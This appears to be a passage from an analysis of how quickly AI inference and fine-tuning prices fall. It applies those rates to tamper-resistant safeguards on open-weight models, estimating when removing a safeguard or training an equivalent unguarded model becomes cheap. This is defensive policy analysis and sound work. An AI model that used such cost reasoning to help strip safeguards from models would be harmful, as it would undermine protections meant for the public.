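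The 13-fold yearly fall in price comes mostly from switching models, which doesn't help someone who has to fine-tune a particular model. Dividing a fine-tuning estimate by 13 for each year that passes would therefore be a mistake. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, a 75% score on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question with a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

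Two studies separate the price of a fixed level of ability from the price of a fixed model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, followed list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many companies. Both found that prices for a given level of ability fell much faster than the prices of models already on sale:

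| Study | What stays fixed | Fall in price per year | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score, using the cheapest model that reaches it | 92% | 13 |
| Zhang, Zhang and Xu | Ability, speed and other features | 71% | 3.4 |
| Zhu | Ability | 40% | 1.7 |
| Zhang, Zhang and Xu | The model | 14% | 1.2 |
| Zhu | The model | 7% | 1.1 |

The first three rates differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a score, while the other two studies cover models across the market, including many that cost far more than a buyer needs to pay. Zhu's 40% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Both studies show little change in the price of a fixed model, though. When Zhang, Zhang and Xu gave heavily used models more weight, the prices of existing models rose by about 11% a year, because the introductory prices of two popular models ended.

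The price of a given level of performance can fall sharply while the price of a particular model stays the same. According to EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices*, the price of using a model that scores 86 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell about 99.5%, or 200-fold, between March 2023 and February 2025. GPT-4 scored roughly 86 at launch, but OpenAI charged the same price for it in September 2026 as in 2023.

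All these figures are for inference, and training prices have changed even less. OpenAI charged $8 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-3.5 in 2023 and the same three years later. If that price had fallen 13-fold each year, it would have dropped to less than half a cent. Even a customer who switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would have saved less on training than on inference.

The cost of training a fixed model will probably fall slowly, because the arithmetic per training token stays about the same. Kimi K3, for example, will still have 104 billion active parameters next year. Training it can get cheaper if chips get cheaper, if sellers keep them busier or accept lower profits, or if somebody finds a more efficient way to fine-tune. LoRA made fine-tuning more efficient, but it reduced the arithmetic by only about a third.

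Falling prices may not always mean falling costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies run at a loss, so part of the fall in prices could be a subsidy. If that subsidy ended, prices could rise even if the technology stayed the same.

### A forecast from 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) calculated that running GPT-4 on a security task cost an average of $3.52 per run, at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Because GPT-3.5's cost had dropped more than threefold in a year, they expected GPT-4's to drop too, a forecast that can now be checked.

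They were right that the same work would soon be cheaper, but the saving came from a new model. They used the prices of GPT-4 Turbo, whose successor, GPT-4o, eventually cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The average run used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens, so it would have cost 88 cents with GPT-4o, a quarter of its cost with GPT-4 Turbo. The price of the original GPT-4 didn't fall, and a customer with a fine-tuned copy of it would have had to pay for fine-tuning again before switching.

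The fall in GPT-3.5's price was a weaker precedent than it looked. Its input price eventually fell by 75%, partly through new versions of the model, but its output price fell by only 25%. The precedent suited a task that was almost all input, but would have been much less useful for one that required a lot of output.

### How long a $10,000 barrier lasts

The Effective Altruism Forum post on tamper resistance used yearly falls of 1.4-fold and 4.2-fold to work out what a safeguard must cost to undo today if undoing it is still to cost $10,000 in three years. The result is very sensitive to the rate, because three years of decline means cubing it:

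| Yearly fall in cost | What falls at about this rate | Cost required today |
|---|---|---|
| None | OpenAI's price for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, 2023 to 2026 | $10,000 |
| 1.4-fold | The cost of computing, from better hardware | $27,000 |
| 4.2-fold | The cost of training some model to a given standard | $740,000 |
| 13-fold | The cost of reaching a given benchmark score | $22 million |

The post's lower rate is more relevant for a fixed open-weight model, but it isn't guaranteed. Better chips lower the cost of fine-tuning only if rental prices reflect the improvement, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* said in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The choice of seller can also matter more than years of progress. Renting a chip for $2 an hour instead of $8 cuts the cost by a factor of 4, while three years of progress at the post's rate cuts it by a factor of 2.7.

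Hardware progress may also help inference more than training. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Those figures measure how much hardware exists, not what it costs, but they suggest that newer chips are improving fastest in areas inference depends on, such as memory. If so, a forecast based on inference prices would overestimate how fast training costs will fall.

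The higher rate includes another factor of 3 for better algorithms, most of which doesn't apply to an existing model. That factor is disputed even for new models. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a far higher figure, though a commenter considers it an overestimate. Replacing 3 with 60 in the forum post's calculation would raise the required cost from $740,000 to about $5.9 billion. No safeguard on a model that cost less than that to train could meet that target, because an attacker could train a new model for less.

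The higher rate does make sense for training from scratch. If a model cost $10 million to train, training an equivalent would cost under $100,000 after a little over three years if the cost fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, and after nearly 14 years if it fell by a factor of 1.4. Someone could then get around even a perfect safeguard for under $100,000 by training an equivalent model. Neither date is precise because, according to the post, algorithms improve in jumps.

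Starting from the $200 figure for a model with 7 billion parameters, the post also calculates how quickly the cost of undoing a safeguard would have to grow with model size for the safeguard to pass the three-year test. For a model with 700 billion parameters, the scaling exponent would have to be about 1.1 at the lower rate and 1.8 at the higher one. In Glarou and Jaggi's small models, only suppression scaled that steeply. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the exponent would have to be 2.1 or 3.6, so the $200 safeguard would almost certainly fail.

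The right rate depends on whether the attacker needs a particular model or just a certain level of ability. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier. Suppose a model the size of Qwen 3.8 27B matched Kimi K3 a year from now. At today's prices, the 263,229-token job would cost $1.08 on the smaller model instead of $8.57, an eightfold fall, even if the price of training Kimi K3 never changed. Removing Kimi K3's safeguard would cost as much as before, but the safeguard would protect very little unless the smaller model had one too.
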